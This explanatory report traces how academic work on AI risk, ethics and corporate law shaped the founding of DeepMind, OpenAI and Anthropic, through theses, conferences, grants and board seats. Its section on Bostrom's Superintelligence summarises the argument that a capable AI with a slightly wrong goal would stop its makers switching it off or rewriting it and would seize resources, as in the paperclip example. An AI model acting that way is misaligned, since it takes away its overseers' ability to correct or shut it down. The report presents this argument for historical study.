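# How academic debate about AI ethics and policy influenced the founding of AI labs

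## The academic debates, the labs and what counts as influence

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers and engineers founded OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with several other former OpenAI employees. All the founders took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and founders of all three companies said it could be dangerous. Each company also tried an unusual form of governance. DeepMind's founders sought independent oversight of their technology when they sold the company to Google, and for years afterwards. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Anthropic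 is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to balance shareholder returns against a stated public purpose. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of its directors.

Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers had written for years about the dangers of AI and about companies with purposes beyond profit. It is hard to tell how much they influenced the founders, because rivalry, ambition, the need to recruit researchers and the legal structures already available to companies could also explain many of the founders' choices. The table lists the main works and institutes alongside the companies. Most of the research dates come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

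| Year | Research, institutions and law | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others start the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | |
| 2003 | Nick Bostrom publishes "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" | |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford; a symposium on machine ethics meets | |
| 2008 | Steve Omohundro publishes "The Basic AI Drives" | |
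| 2010 | | DeepMind begins |
| 2012 | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk begins at Cambridge | |
| 2013 | Delaware adopts its law on public benefit corporations | |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; a first workshop on fairness in machine learning meets in December | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2015 | Researchers sign an open letter on safe and beneficial AI | OpenAI begins (December) |
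| 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appears | |
| 2018 | The first full conference on fairness, accountability and transparency meets | OpenAI publishes its Charter |
| 2021 | | Anthropic begins |

Dates alone rule out some claims of influence. *Superintelligence* came out four years after DeepMind began, so any worries DeepMind's founders had in 2010 came from older papers, blogs, conversation or fiction. Fairness research barely existed as a field when OpenAI's founders were making their plans. Anthropic's founders could draw on all of this work and had written some of it. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were lead authors on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

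### The bodies of thought

Machine ethics is the study of how to build a machine that behaves well. The 2005 symposium brought computer scientists and philosophers together to discuss what *The status of machine ethics* (2007), a report on the meeting, calls "the ultimate goal of creating an ethical machine". In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) described a program that could, within a limited domain, abstract an ethical principle from examples of correct judgments and then use it to guide its own behaviour. Machines that might outthink their makers were a marginal topic. Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on super-intelligent machines in 2002, submitted a paper on their ethics and politics, but the organisers rejected it and offered him a poster instead. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that every paper on implementation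 but one relied on logic, whereas he thought reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) was the essence of intelligence. Five years later, DeepMind focused on reinforcement learning. Machine ethicists thus had little to offer a founder on technique, and they were not writing about who should control a company, so they are an unlikely source for the labs' governance.

Existential-risk research has a much better claim to influence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was writing about such risks by 2001 and moved to Oxford soon after. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of it started the Future of Humanity Institute, paying for a few researchers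 for three years. Bostrom's staff did not have to teach and, over time, faced less and less pressure to publish through the usual academic routes. The institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement in its early years, and AI became its main focus only in the early 2010s, after DeepMind was founded. The institute closed in April 2024.

Cambridge followed with its own centre in 2012. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) names its founders as the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and gives AI as its main topic. Rees's involvement shows how far opinion had moved. He had earlier placed two leading prophets of runaway machine intelligence "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", as Burden et al. (2023) point out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.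 *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces today's technical work on AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, by way of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It also finds a heavy influence from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good.

Fairness and accountability research deals with harm from systems already in use. Scholars had written about bias in computer systems since the 1990s, but the field took shape mostly after 2014. That year, a White House review of "big data" directly prompted a NeurIPS workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, whose abstract lists commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing as areas of concern. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil attended and reported on it in a post on her blog mathbabe, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency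 in big data models* (2014). She had left a job in 2011 to study these questions, when, as far as she knew, nobody was paying attention to them. By February 2018 the organisers of the first full conference, ACM FAccT (2018), expected more than 450 people.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, regards the difference between AI ethics research and research on existential risk as mostly one of emphasis, though the two communities have quarrelled. Their different vocabularies are useful for tracing influence. A founder who had learned from fairness researchers would probably write about discrimination, opaque decisions and outside testing of systems, while one who had learned from Bostrom would write about control, extinction and the behaviour of rival projects.

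Legal scholars were arguing about corporate purpose long before AI existed. In 1931 and 1932, Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd debated in the *Harvard Law Review* whether directors hold their powers in trust for shareholders alone or also owe something to workers, customers and the public. In 2010, American states began to pass laws for companies that commit to a public benefit, and Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, adopted its version in 2013. This scholarship can influence founders who have never read it, when they follow a lawyer's advice to adopt a legal form that it helped shape.

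### The argument of *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets out why a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field, might be catastrophic by default. His argument rests mainly on two theses, which Brundage (2015) explains clearly in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a mind as able as Einstein's could want only to count blades of grass. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to share some intermediate goals, such as continuing to exist, keeping their final goals intact and acquiring resources. Together, the theses imply that a very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to stop its makers from switching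 it off or rewriting it. Unlike the makers of ordinary software, they might not get the chance to fix the mistake in a later version. If projects are racing and whoever stops to take precautions falls behind, the least careful project may finish first.

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that is given the job of making paperclips and turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Burden et al. explain why the obvious fix, limiting the number of paperclips, does not work. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep recounting and to take over more and more of the planet to do so.

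None of this is alarming if the machine is weak. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's map of the argument, accordingly lists as a separate premise that the machine would have the means to bring any resources on Earth, people included, under its control. Bostrom supports that premise with a claim about speed. He treats the growth of intelligence as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

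The rate at which a system improves is optimisation power, the effort going into making it smarter, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve further. Once the system can do its own AI research, each improvement increases optimisation power. If recalcitrance does not rise as fast, growth accelerates, and one project could get far ahead of all the others.

This was the most disputed part of the book. Brundage reports the economist Robin Hanson's objection that intelligence consists of many separate skills with "no one place to improve it", so a single project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that extra funding for a technology speeds it up much, which casts doubt on the numerator. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought at the time that AI progress might stall as complexity grew. A founder who sided with these critics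 could still worry about machines that resist correction, and so have good reason to fund safety research, but would have much less reason to care which company gets to AGI first or who controls it. The governance experiments make most sense for people who accepted the claim about speed, or something close to it.

Someone could accept the whole argument and still have no reason to start a company. Bostrom told an interviewer, in Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely. He also hoped that designers could set a system's initial conditions so that people survive what follows, which a founder could read as an invitation. But to see the danger as a reason to start a lab, a founder must also believe that somebody will build superintelligence anyway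 and that their own group would be more careful than the others, which is a very convenient belief for an ambitious person.

### Ideas from outside the universities

Much of this thinking started outside universities. Yudkowsky left high school and taught himself. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to create a friendly, self-improving AI and later turned to preventing a dangerous one. He and Bostrom had known each other through the Extropians, an online community of people who hoped to overcome human biological limits. From 2006 he wrote for Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, and his posts there became the basis for the forum LessWrong. The habit of working in public and outside journals lasted. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the AI safety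 community through its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

This world had close ties to Oxford. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a scholarly collection with a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI, and the two later wrote a paper together, which Ough treats as the moment when Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia. *Superintelligence* borrows from him openly, for instance in remarking that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. The same idea was therefore available in a university press book, in a blog post and over dinner. A founder who picked it up from LessWrong was influenced by Yudkowsky but perhaps not by Oxford, so calling an influence academic requires some evidence that it came through a university post, a university institute or a scholarly publication.

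Part of what the academics added was respectability. Brundage noted that before 2014 the long-term risks of AI had been discussed mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books, and he thought Bostrom's treatment was clearer, more rigorous and more complete than any of them. This respectability could matter a good deal to someone who had to persuade investors or professors, even if they had worried about the risks for years.

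An entrepreneur could also have come to worry about advanced AI without Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Timelines Wiki lists a 2004 book on catastrophes by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, and quotes the Singularity Institute's successor organisation as finding his analysis apparently independent of the Bostrom–Yudkowsky tradition.

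The distinction between the research community and companies was also unclear at the time. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists OpenAI, along with a university centre at Berkeley and the AI Now Institute, among the research groups that the AI community had set up to understand and shape AI's effects on society.

### Four tests of influence

Historians of ideas have long distrusted the word "influence". Quentin Skinner, in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), warned that historians may wrongly infer a debt when a passage merely reminds them of an earlier one. Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, sets out Skinner's three conditions for influence: the later writer must have studied the earlier one and hold a genuinely similar doctrine, must have been unable to find that doctrine elsewhere, and must have been very unlikely to arrive at it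 independently. Hardly any claim of influence meets all three. Carvalho's own criteria are a little less strict, and he gives weight to whether the later writer openly acknowledged the debt.

Combining the two gives four tests for the founders of AI companies.

1. Access: the founder had met the idea before making the choice in question.
2. Credit: the founder named the source at the time.
3. Specific match: the founder's words or arrangements share details with the source that two people would be unlikely to hit on separately.
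4. No better explanation: no rival account, such as commercial advantage or legal advice, explains the choice at least as well.

Carvalho gives Catherine II of Russia as an example of a case that passes. In the 1760s she drew up instructions for a new legal code, and at least 245 of their 526 articles came from the French philosopher Montesquieu. She had been reading him since 1754, and she wrote to a friend that she had pillaged his book without naming him. Even so, she read him to reform Russia, which had never been his purpose.

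The tests differ in what a pass or a failure proves. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011), a guide to drawing causal conclusions from single cases, distinguishes a "hoop test", which a hypothesis must pass to survive, from "smoking gun" evidence, which goes far towards confirming it. Access to an idea is a hoop test, because a founder who never encountered the idea cannot have taken it from anyone, but thousands of people encountered Bostrom's ideas and founded nothing. A detailed match between a founder's ideas and a source the founder credits in private is closer to a smoking gun. The absence of such evidence proves much less, since people forget their sources or have reasons to hide them. In a 2019 addendum, Collier notes that rival explanations can be compatible, as when a founder both fears AI and wants to beat Google.

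A failed access test may also mean only that the record is incomplete. Skinner thought he could show that Thomas Hobbes's supposed influence on John Locke did not meet his conditions. *Under the Influence* (Stanton and Stuart-Buttle, 2024) reports that a historian then rediscovered a memoir describing the young Locke as an avid reader of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which reopened the question. The record can be incomplete for companies too, because they keep their letters private until a lawsuit makes them public.

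An invented case shows how to apply the tests. Suppose a company called Larkfield opens in 2017 with a charter that commits it to publish its safety tests ninety days before any release and to let two outside scientists veto the release. A law professor had proposed the same terms in a 2014 article. The founder's calendar shows that she attended the professor's seminar in 2015, so she had access to the idea. In a 2016 email, she tells her partner to "use the ninety-day rule from the seminar". This private credit, given at the time, is much stronger evidence than a first mention of the professor in a 2023 interview would be. The match is also specific, because many people want companies to publish safety tests but few would independently choose both ninety days and two scientists. But a letter then shows that Larkfield's main investor, afraid of lawsuits, refused to fund the company unless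 it accepted some outside check. Larkfield therefore accepted oversight because its investor required it, not because the article persuaded it, though the article supplied the details.

### Motive, design and language

Larkfield's professor influenced the design of its governance but had no visible effect on the motive for founding it. With the real companies, too, an idea may have moved a founder to act, shaped the company's rules, or supplied words for its announcements. Each kind of influence calls for different evidence. The best evidence of influence on motive is what founders wrote privately before the company existed and what they gave up for the idea. The best evidence of influence on design is dated drafts, contracts and legal filings. Influence on public language is the easiest to study because anyone can compare two texts, but a company can also borrow a philosopher's phrase with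 very little effort.

The evidence for the influence of *Superintelligence* varies by kind of influence. Ough records that Altman, before OpenAI existed, called the book "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. This shows that Altman knew the book and credited it for a belief, which has some bearing on his motive, though he may have had other motives too. The remark has almost no bearing on design. Brundage faulted the book's final chapters for offering few concrete suggestions and for not explaining how to get competing companies to cooperate, so the source of a board structure or an investment contract has to be sought elsewhere. The resemblance in language is closer, because Bostrom proposed that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and OpenAI's founders promised something similar. But Brundage had already observed in 2015 that calls to build shared values into technology were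 not new, so a promise to benefit humanity, taken alone, is no stronger evidence of Bostrom's influence than of many other people's.

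## Careers, conferences and funding that linked researchers to founders

Access is the easiest of the four tests to check, because theses, conference programmes and grant announcements are dated. These records leave little doubt that founders of all three companies knew the research on existential risk, and some of them knew the researchers well. It is harder to tell what effect this contact had. A conference programme that lists two people shows that they could have met, and a payment shows that somebody wanted a project to go ahead, but neither shows that an idea passed from one person to another.

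### DeepMind's thesis, lecture and first investors

The best evidence about any of the founders is Legg's (2008) doctoral thesis, which he wrote two years before he co-founded DeepMind. *Machine Super Intelligence* studies the mathematics of AIXI, an idealised agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised. AIXI considers the computable worlds that fit what it has observed, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward across them. Nobody can build AIXI because it would need infinite computing power, but it let Legg reason about extremely capable machines without waiting for one to exist.

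In his last chapter he asked whether anyone should build such a machine. He argued that the brain is a physical machine and probably far from the best one possible, since a microchip wire carries signals about four million times faster than a nerve fibre. Researchers might reach machine intelligence through theory, brain simulation or artificial evolution. All these attempts might fail, but nobody could be sure they would. If one succeeded, somebody would soon build a larger version, and the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good described in 1965 could follow. Societies take decades or centuries to settle ethical questions, so waiting until success looked likely would leave too little time.

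In 2008, when he had no company to promote, Legg called the Singularity Institute perhaps "the premier organisation" for safe and beneficial AI. He also discussed Yudkowsky's ideas about "Friendly AI" (AI designed to stay safe for people however intelligent it becomes) and listed Bostrom and Rees among those who had warned of the dangers. He therefore passes the tests of access and credit.

It is less clear whether this was academic influence. Legg observed that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals, and that academics generally avoided the subject. Yet he wrote this in a university thesis supported by a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation and examined by a committee of professors. The Singularity Institute also drew on academic work. It included Hutter's work in its core readings, and a doctoral student associated with it was examining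 whether the theory of AIXI could help study the safety of intelligent machines. According to an older copy of Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, Legg won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian namesake.

Legg might have started worrying without any of them. He described a superintelligent machine as one that can achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments, which doesn't require the goals to be good. After four years of working with AIXI, he could have noticed the problem himself or picked it up from Good. The thesis is strong evidence that Legg knew the risk literature and took it seriously, but weaker evidence that he would have thought differently without it. The thesis has no bearing on DeepMind's later demands for independent oversight, because Legg did not discuss how to govern a company.

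On 31 October 2009 Legg, by then a researcher at University College London, gave a public lecture at Birkbeck College in London. The Lecture List's advertisement ended with a question much like the one in his thesis: "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?" Two days later Wood (2009) described the last of the 43 slides on his blog, in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg expected that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion calculations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for a kind of layered neural network, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and the more promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops, but nobody would yet have a practical theory of Friendly AI.

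About a year later, Legg helped start another group working on AGI. The slide's assumption that somebody will build AGI regardless makes this a little less strange. Wood's summary includes no claim that Legg's own group would be more careful.

Legg and Hassabis first met at University College London in 2009, according to a 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, so the lecture records what Legg thought in the year they met. Wood's account does not show that Hassabis came to share these fears there, since it does not place him in the audience of fifty. Legg may have given Hassabis a partner and a vocabulary for the dangers, but Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines long before they met. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the magazine *1843*, reports that in 1997 Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master of his plan to write a program that would beat the best human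 Go player. A friend from his Cambridge days recalled that at twenty Hassabis was already working out what he needed to do before going into AI.

The Singularity Institute helped DeepMind raise money by providing an introduction to Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the institute's annual Singularity Summit. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the summit in San Francisco about what neuroscience could offer people building AGI. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, mainly because he wanted a minute with Thiel. Hassabis declined to be interviewed and most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously, so this account of Hassabis's motive is second-hand. DeepMind went on to raise £2 million, of which £1.4 million came from Thiel.

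Thiel had told the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly outstrips ours, would take too long to arrive. A robot uprising worried him less. DeepMind therefore found its main backer through a conference run by people worried about AI, though he was not especially worried himself. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and another early investor, did fear what AI might do. But Thiel provided 70% of that first £2 million, so DeepMind depended little on investors who feared AI to get started.

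Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference in 2012 and then visited his rocket factory, where Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. In *The control key* (2023), an article in *TIME*, Hassabis recalls telling him to add AI to the list of threats, since machines might become superintelligent and surpass us. Hassabis gave this account about a decade later, and it flatters him. If it is accurate, Musk heard the argument from a founder who was building an AI company, three years before OpenAI began and two years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The argument may still have originated in research on existential risk and reached Hassabis through Legg.

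### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

Many of the people in this report attended a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. It was held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others had started in 2014. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three of DeepMind's founders on the scientific organising committee, along with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from the Cambridge humanities centre CRASSH, says that Tallinn paid for the conference.

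On the Sunday afternoon, Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Legg and Yudkowsky were among the panellists. Robin Hanson, Bostrom's critic, also attended the conference, so Musk could have heard objections to Bostrom's argument as well as the argument itself. It is impossible to check whether anybody changed his mind, because the organisers admitted no journalists and nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission.

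The group photograph shows Musk, Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's research director that December, and Paul Christiano, who later worked there on safety. The caption does not list Sam Altman, Greg Brockman or Dario Amodei. Musk and Sutskever so had direct access to Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the year they helped start OpenAI, while Altman's access came through his reading. DeepMind's founders had been running a company for four years and had helped to draw up the conference programme, so they were organising this debate more than learning from it.

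Academics from other traditions also came. The legal scholar Ryan Calo gave an opening talk on AI and the law, economists discussed jobs and wages, and sessions on the last morning covered liability for self-driving cars, criminal uses of AI and autonomous weapons. Bill Hibbard, from the machine ethics debate, is in the photograph. Discrimination by automated systems did not appear in the programme, although the first workshop on fairness in machine learning had met only weeks before. A founder who learned about AI policy from this weekend would have heard a good deal about extinction and accidents involving self-driving cars, but probably very little about biased software.

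On 11 January the institute released an open letter. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) summarises its main point as being that AI was progressing so fast that it was time to study how to make it robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The Cambridge centre's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (CSER, 2015) reports that over 70 scientists and safety researchers were among the signatories, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and DeepMind's three founders. The letter is a poor guide to what any of them believed, because someone could support research on robust AI out of concern about Bostrom's paperclip machine or out of a wish for software that works properly.

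Four days later the centre announced that Musk was giving $10 million for research, most of it technical. The Future of Life Institute credited the letter and quoted Musk as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. His statement, made at the time, is unusually direct testimony that academic opinion moved a future founder to act. But the institute was about to administer his gift and had reason to favour this explanation. Musk's worry also began before the conference, since CSER (2015) identifies him as already one of its advisers and Hassabis's memory of the rocket factory points to earlier concern. Agreement from respected researchers may have persuaded Musk only that a problem he already worried about was ready for funding.

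The money went from the founder to the academics. In July 2015, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark 2015) announced awards totaling about $7 million over three years to 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals. Roughly a sixth of that, $1,186,000, came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* adds that Open Philanthropy worked closely with the institute while proposals were being submitted and reviewed. Some grants were small and specific. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports one of $136,000 to study how people could keep meaningful control over AI weapons. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports a £1 million grant to Bostrom's institute and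 the Cambridge centre for joint work on technical and policy questions.

Five months before he helped start OpenAI, Musk was helping to fund the philosophers who may have influenced it. The funding is consistent with their having influenced him, since people often fund those who have persuaded them. But from July 2015, a scholar at Oxford or Cambridge who wrote about how an AI company should behave may well have been doing so with a founder's money, so a match between the scholar's proposals and the company's promises could reflect influence in either direction.

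After its Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute held another at Asilomar, California, in 2017, where participants worked on a set of principles for beneficial AI. DeepMind and OpenAI had already been founded by then. The conference could still have influenced OpenAI's 2018 Charter and the founders of Anthropic, who started their company four years later.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

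The largest of these payments came when OpenAI was fifteen months old. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) records a grant of $30 million over three years, for which Open Philanthropy received no shares. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee the company's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also offered to improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as Bostrom's institute, which it funded as well.

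Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI was a far more promising channel for academic ideas than the Puerto Rico conference. Someone who knew the risk literature and funded some of the people writing it would sit in on OpenAI's decisions for years. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership and not from the money.

The grant page also describes a change in OpenAI's position on openness. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed that AI should be distributed as broadly as possible. Open Philanthropy disagreed because it thought it might become important to keep some breakthroughs secure against accidents and misuse. OpenAI then wrote that it expected, in the long term, to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns, and Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. This happened before Karnofsky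 joined the board, which makes it harder to credit the change to his influence there. Outside arguments may have persuaded OpenAI. The page links to "Should AI Be Open?", a post on the blog Slate Star Codex that includes an interview with OpenAI's chairs. But OpenAI's researchers may also have reconsidered on their own, or secrecy may have become more attractive because the lab had something valuable to protect.

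The page also disclosed personal ties between the two organisations. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to a company that was working towards transformative AI, advancing research and employing top talent, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It based that judgment largely on the views of its technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano. Ideas were therefore reaching Open Philanthropy from the company it was about to fund at least as surely as they were going the other way.

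Critics noticed the size of the grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously endorsement as a safety project by a funder that safety researchers trusted. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant one-eighth the size, $3.75 million over three years, to Yudkowsky's institute, which had since been renamed and had been warning about AI since before DeepMind existed.

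Open Philanthropy defended its grant by arguing that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, and that a close relationship would help whatever happened. That forecast looks right in hindsight, but it does not answer Hoffman's objection, because a grant can secure a useful board seat and also lend the recipient credibility.

The board seat does not seem to have been hard to get, either. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter remembered Altman extending a friendly invitation to join in, with no hard feelings if the answer was no. The same thread includes a warning that it is difficult to show what any one director changed. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had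 planned to ask nearly the same question about the partnership, namely whether it had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. The grant establishes that Open Philanthropy had regular access to OpenAI from 2017. It cannot explain why anybody founded OpenAI, and any evidence that it shaped the company's rules has to come from the rules themselves.

### Anthropic's friends and investors

By the time of that grant, the future founders of Anthropic already belonged to the circle of people who funded work on AI risk. *了不起的盖茨比* ("The Great Gatsby"), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu in 2026, gives the most detailed account of how they got there. The account is hostile and likens the community around LessWrong to an occult racist order in early twentieth-century Vienna. Its facts deserve some caution, although the details about the shared house and the family tie match Open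 Philanthropy's disclosure.

According to this account, Dario Amodei was a doctoral student in physics at Princeton when, in about 2008, he came across the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded. The next year he gave $10,000 through GiveWell to a medical charity in Africa. He later advised Karnofsky informally on science while working as a researcher at Stanford. None of this involved AI at first. The 2009 donation showed that Amodei cared about health in poor countries and liked to see numerical evidence, though people who equate effective altruism with fear of AI could easily misread it as an early sign of Anthropic.

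Huxiu also reports that in 2012 Karnofsky published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not fund the Singularity Institute. He put the chance that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and unfriendly AI would prove irrelevant or meaningless at over 90%. He thanked Dario Amodei, among others, for comments on a draft. Amodei therefore encountered Yudkowsky's arguments at least four years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", while helping a critic. This rules out that he was a disciple, but it doesn't show what he himself thought, because people comment on drafts they disagree with. Karnofsky later changed his mind enough to make AI risk one of Open Philanthropy's priorities, and Amodei was advising him at the time.

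In May 2021, after Anthropic had been founded, Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in which Moskovitz also took part. In April 2022 the company announced a further $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then among the largest donors to effective altruist causes. About $500 million of it came from FTX and its affiliates. FTX went bankrupt that November, and its administrators later sold FTX's Anthropic shares.

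FTX's investment cannot help explain why anyone founded Anthropic, since the company was over a year old by then. It shows that Bankman-Fried, a rich effective altruist, either thought well of Anthropic or expected it to make money, and it is hard to say which. Tallinn invested closer to the founding and had long paid for research on AI risk. But he had little to teach Dario Amodei and Chris Olah about it, since they had led the work on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

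### Investors who choose founders they agree with

Tallinn backed DeepMind, the Cambridge centre, the Puerto Rico conference and Anthropic. He and a few others may have looked for people who already feared AI, rather than spreading that fear from academia to the companies.

A funder can appear to have spread a belief when it only chose founders who already held it. Suppose forty people want to start AI companies, and four of them fear that AI could cause extinction. A funder with the same fear interviews all forty and backs those four. Ten years later, every company in the funder's portfolio has a worried founder, and a historian with a list of investments might credit the funder with spreading the worry, though it changed no one's mind. Historians can tell the difference by finding out what the founders believed before they took the money.

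| Company and payment | What the main funder wanted | What the founders had said before |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010: £1.4 million from Thiel | Faster technological progress | Legg had warned of disaster in 2008 and 2009 |
| OpenAI, 2017: $30 million from Open Philanthropy | A part in safety and governance | OpenAI had said it expected to keep some technology private for safety |
| Anthropic, 2021: $124 million in a round led by Tallinn | Probably a safer AI company | Amodei and Olah had published on AI safety in 2016 |

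The founders of all three companies held their beliefs before they received funding, which suggests that funders chose them for their views rather than persuading them. Open Philanthropy's written reasons for funding OpenAI included that the company's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned with us". DeepMind's case was different because Thiel shared Legg's expectation that AGI was coming but not much of his alarm, so he may have selected for ambition.

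Founders also choose investors, and can tell them what they want to hear. Legg wrote his 2008 thesis for examiners, so that suspicion doesn't apply to it. OpenAI, however, may have had funders in mind when it made its statement about keeping technology private. It approached Open Philanthropy for money before March 2017, but the grant page doesn't date the approach or show whether OpenAI made the statement before or after it began looking for funds.

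If Tallinn was worried because he had read Yudkowsky, and Anthropic grew faster because Tallinn was worried, then Yudkowsky's writing affected Anthropic even if its founders never learned anything from him. The size of such an effect depends on whether the company could have raised the money elsewhere. OpenAI probably could have, since it had what Open Philanthropy called "significant sources of revenue" of its own. Anthropic's founders included people who had worked on OpenAI's largest language models, so ordinary venture capitalists would presumably have considered investing. But those investors might have been less patient with an unusual corporate structure, in which case a sympathetic first investor would have mattered more for how Anthropic governed itself than for whether it existed.

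Knowing who was friends with whom could settle some of this, but much of the public record of these friendships is gone. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the organisation generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in August 2017, and removed most of the older disclosures from its website to protect people's privacy. It kept a few that others had already discussed publicly or that readers needed to understand a grant, including the paragraph about Karnofsky's housemates and fiancée.

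## What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Much more of the private correspondence between founders is public for OpenAI than for DeepMind or Anthropic, because two of OpenAI's founders fell out. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, OpenAI published some of his old emails in its defence, and court filings revealed many more. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges these messages by date, and its compiler checked each one for accuracy. The founders wrote them to each other years before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence of motive than OpenAI's public announcements. But the founders were also negotiating over money, jobs and power, so each had reason to choose arguments the others would like.

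### Altman's warnings in early 2015

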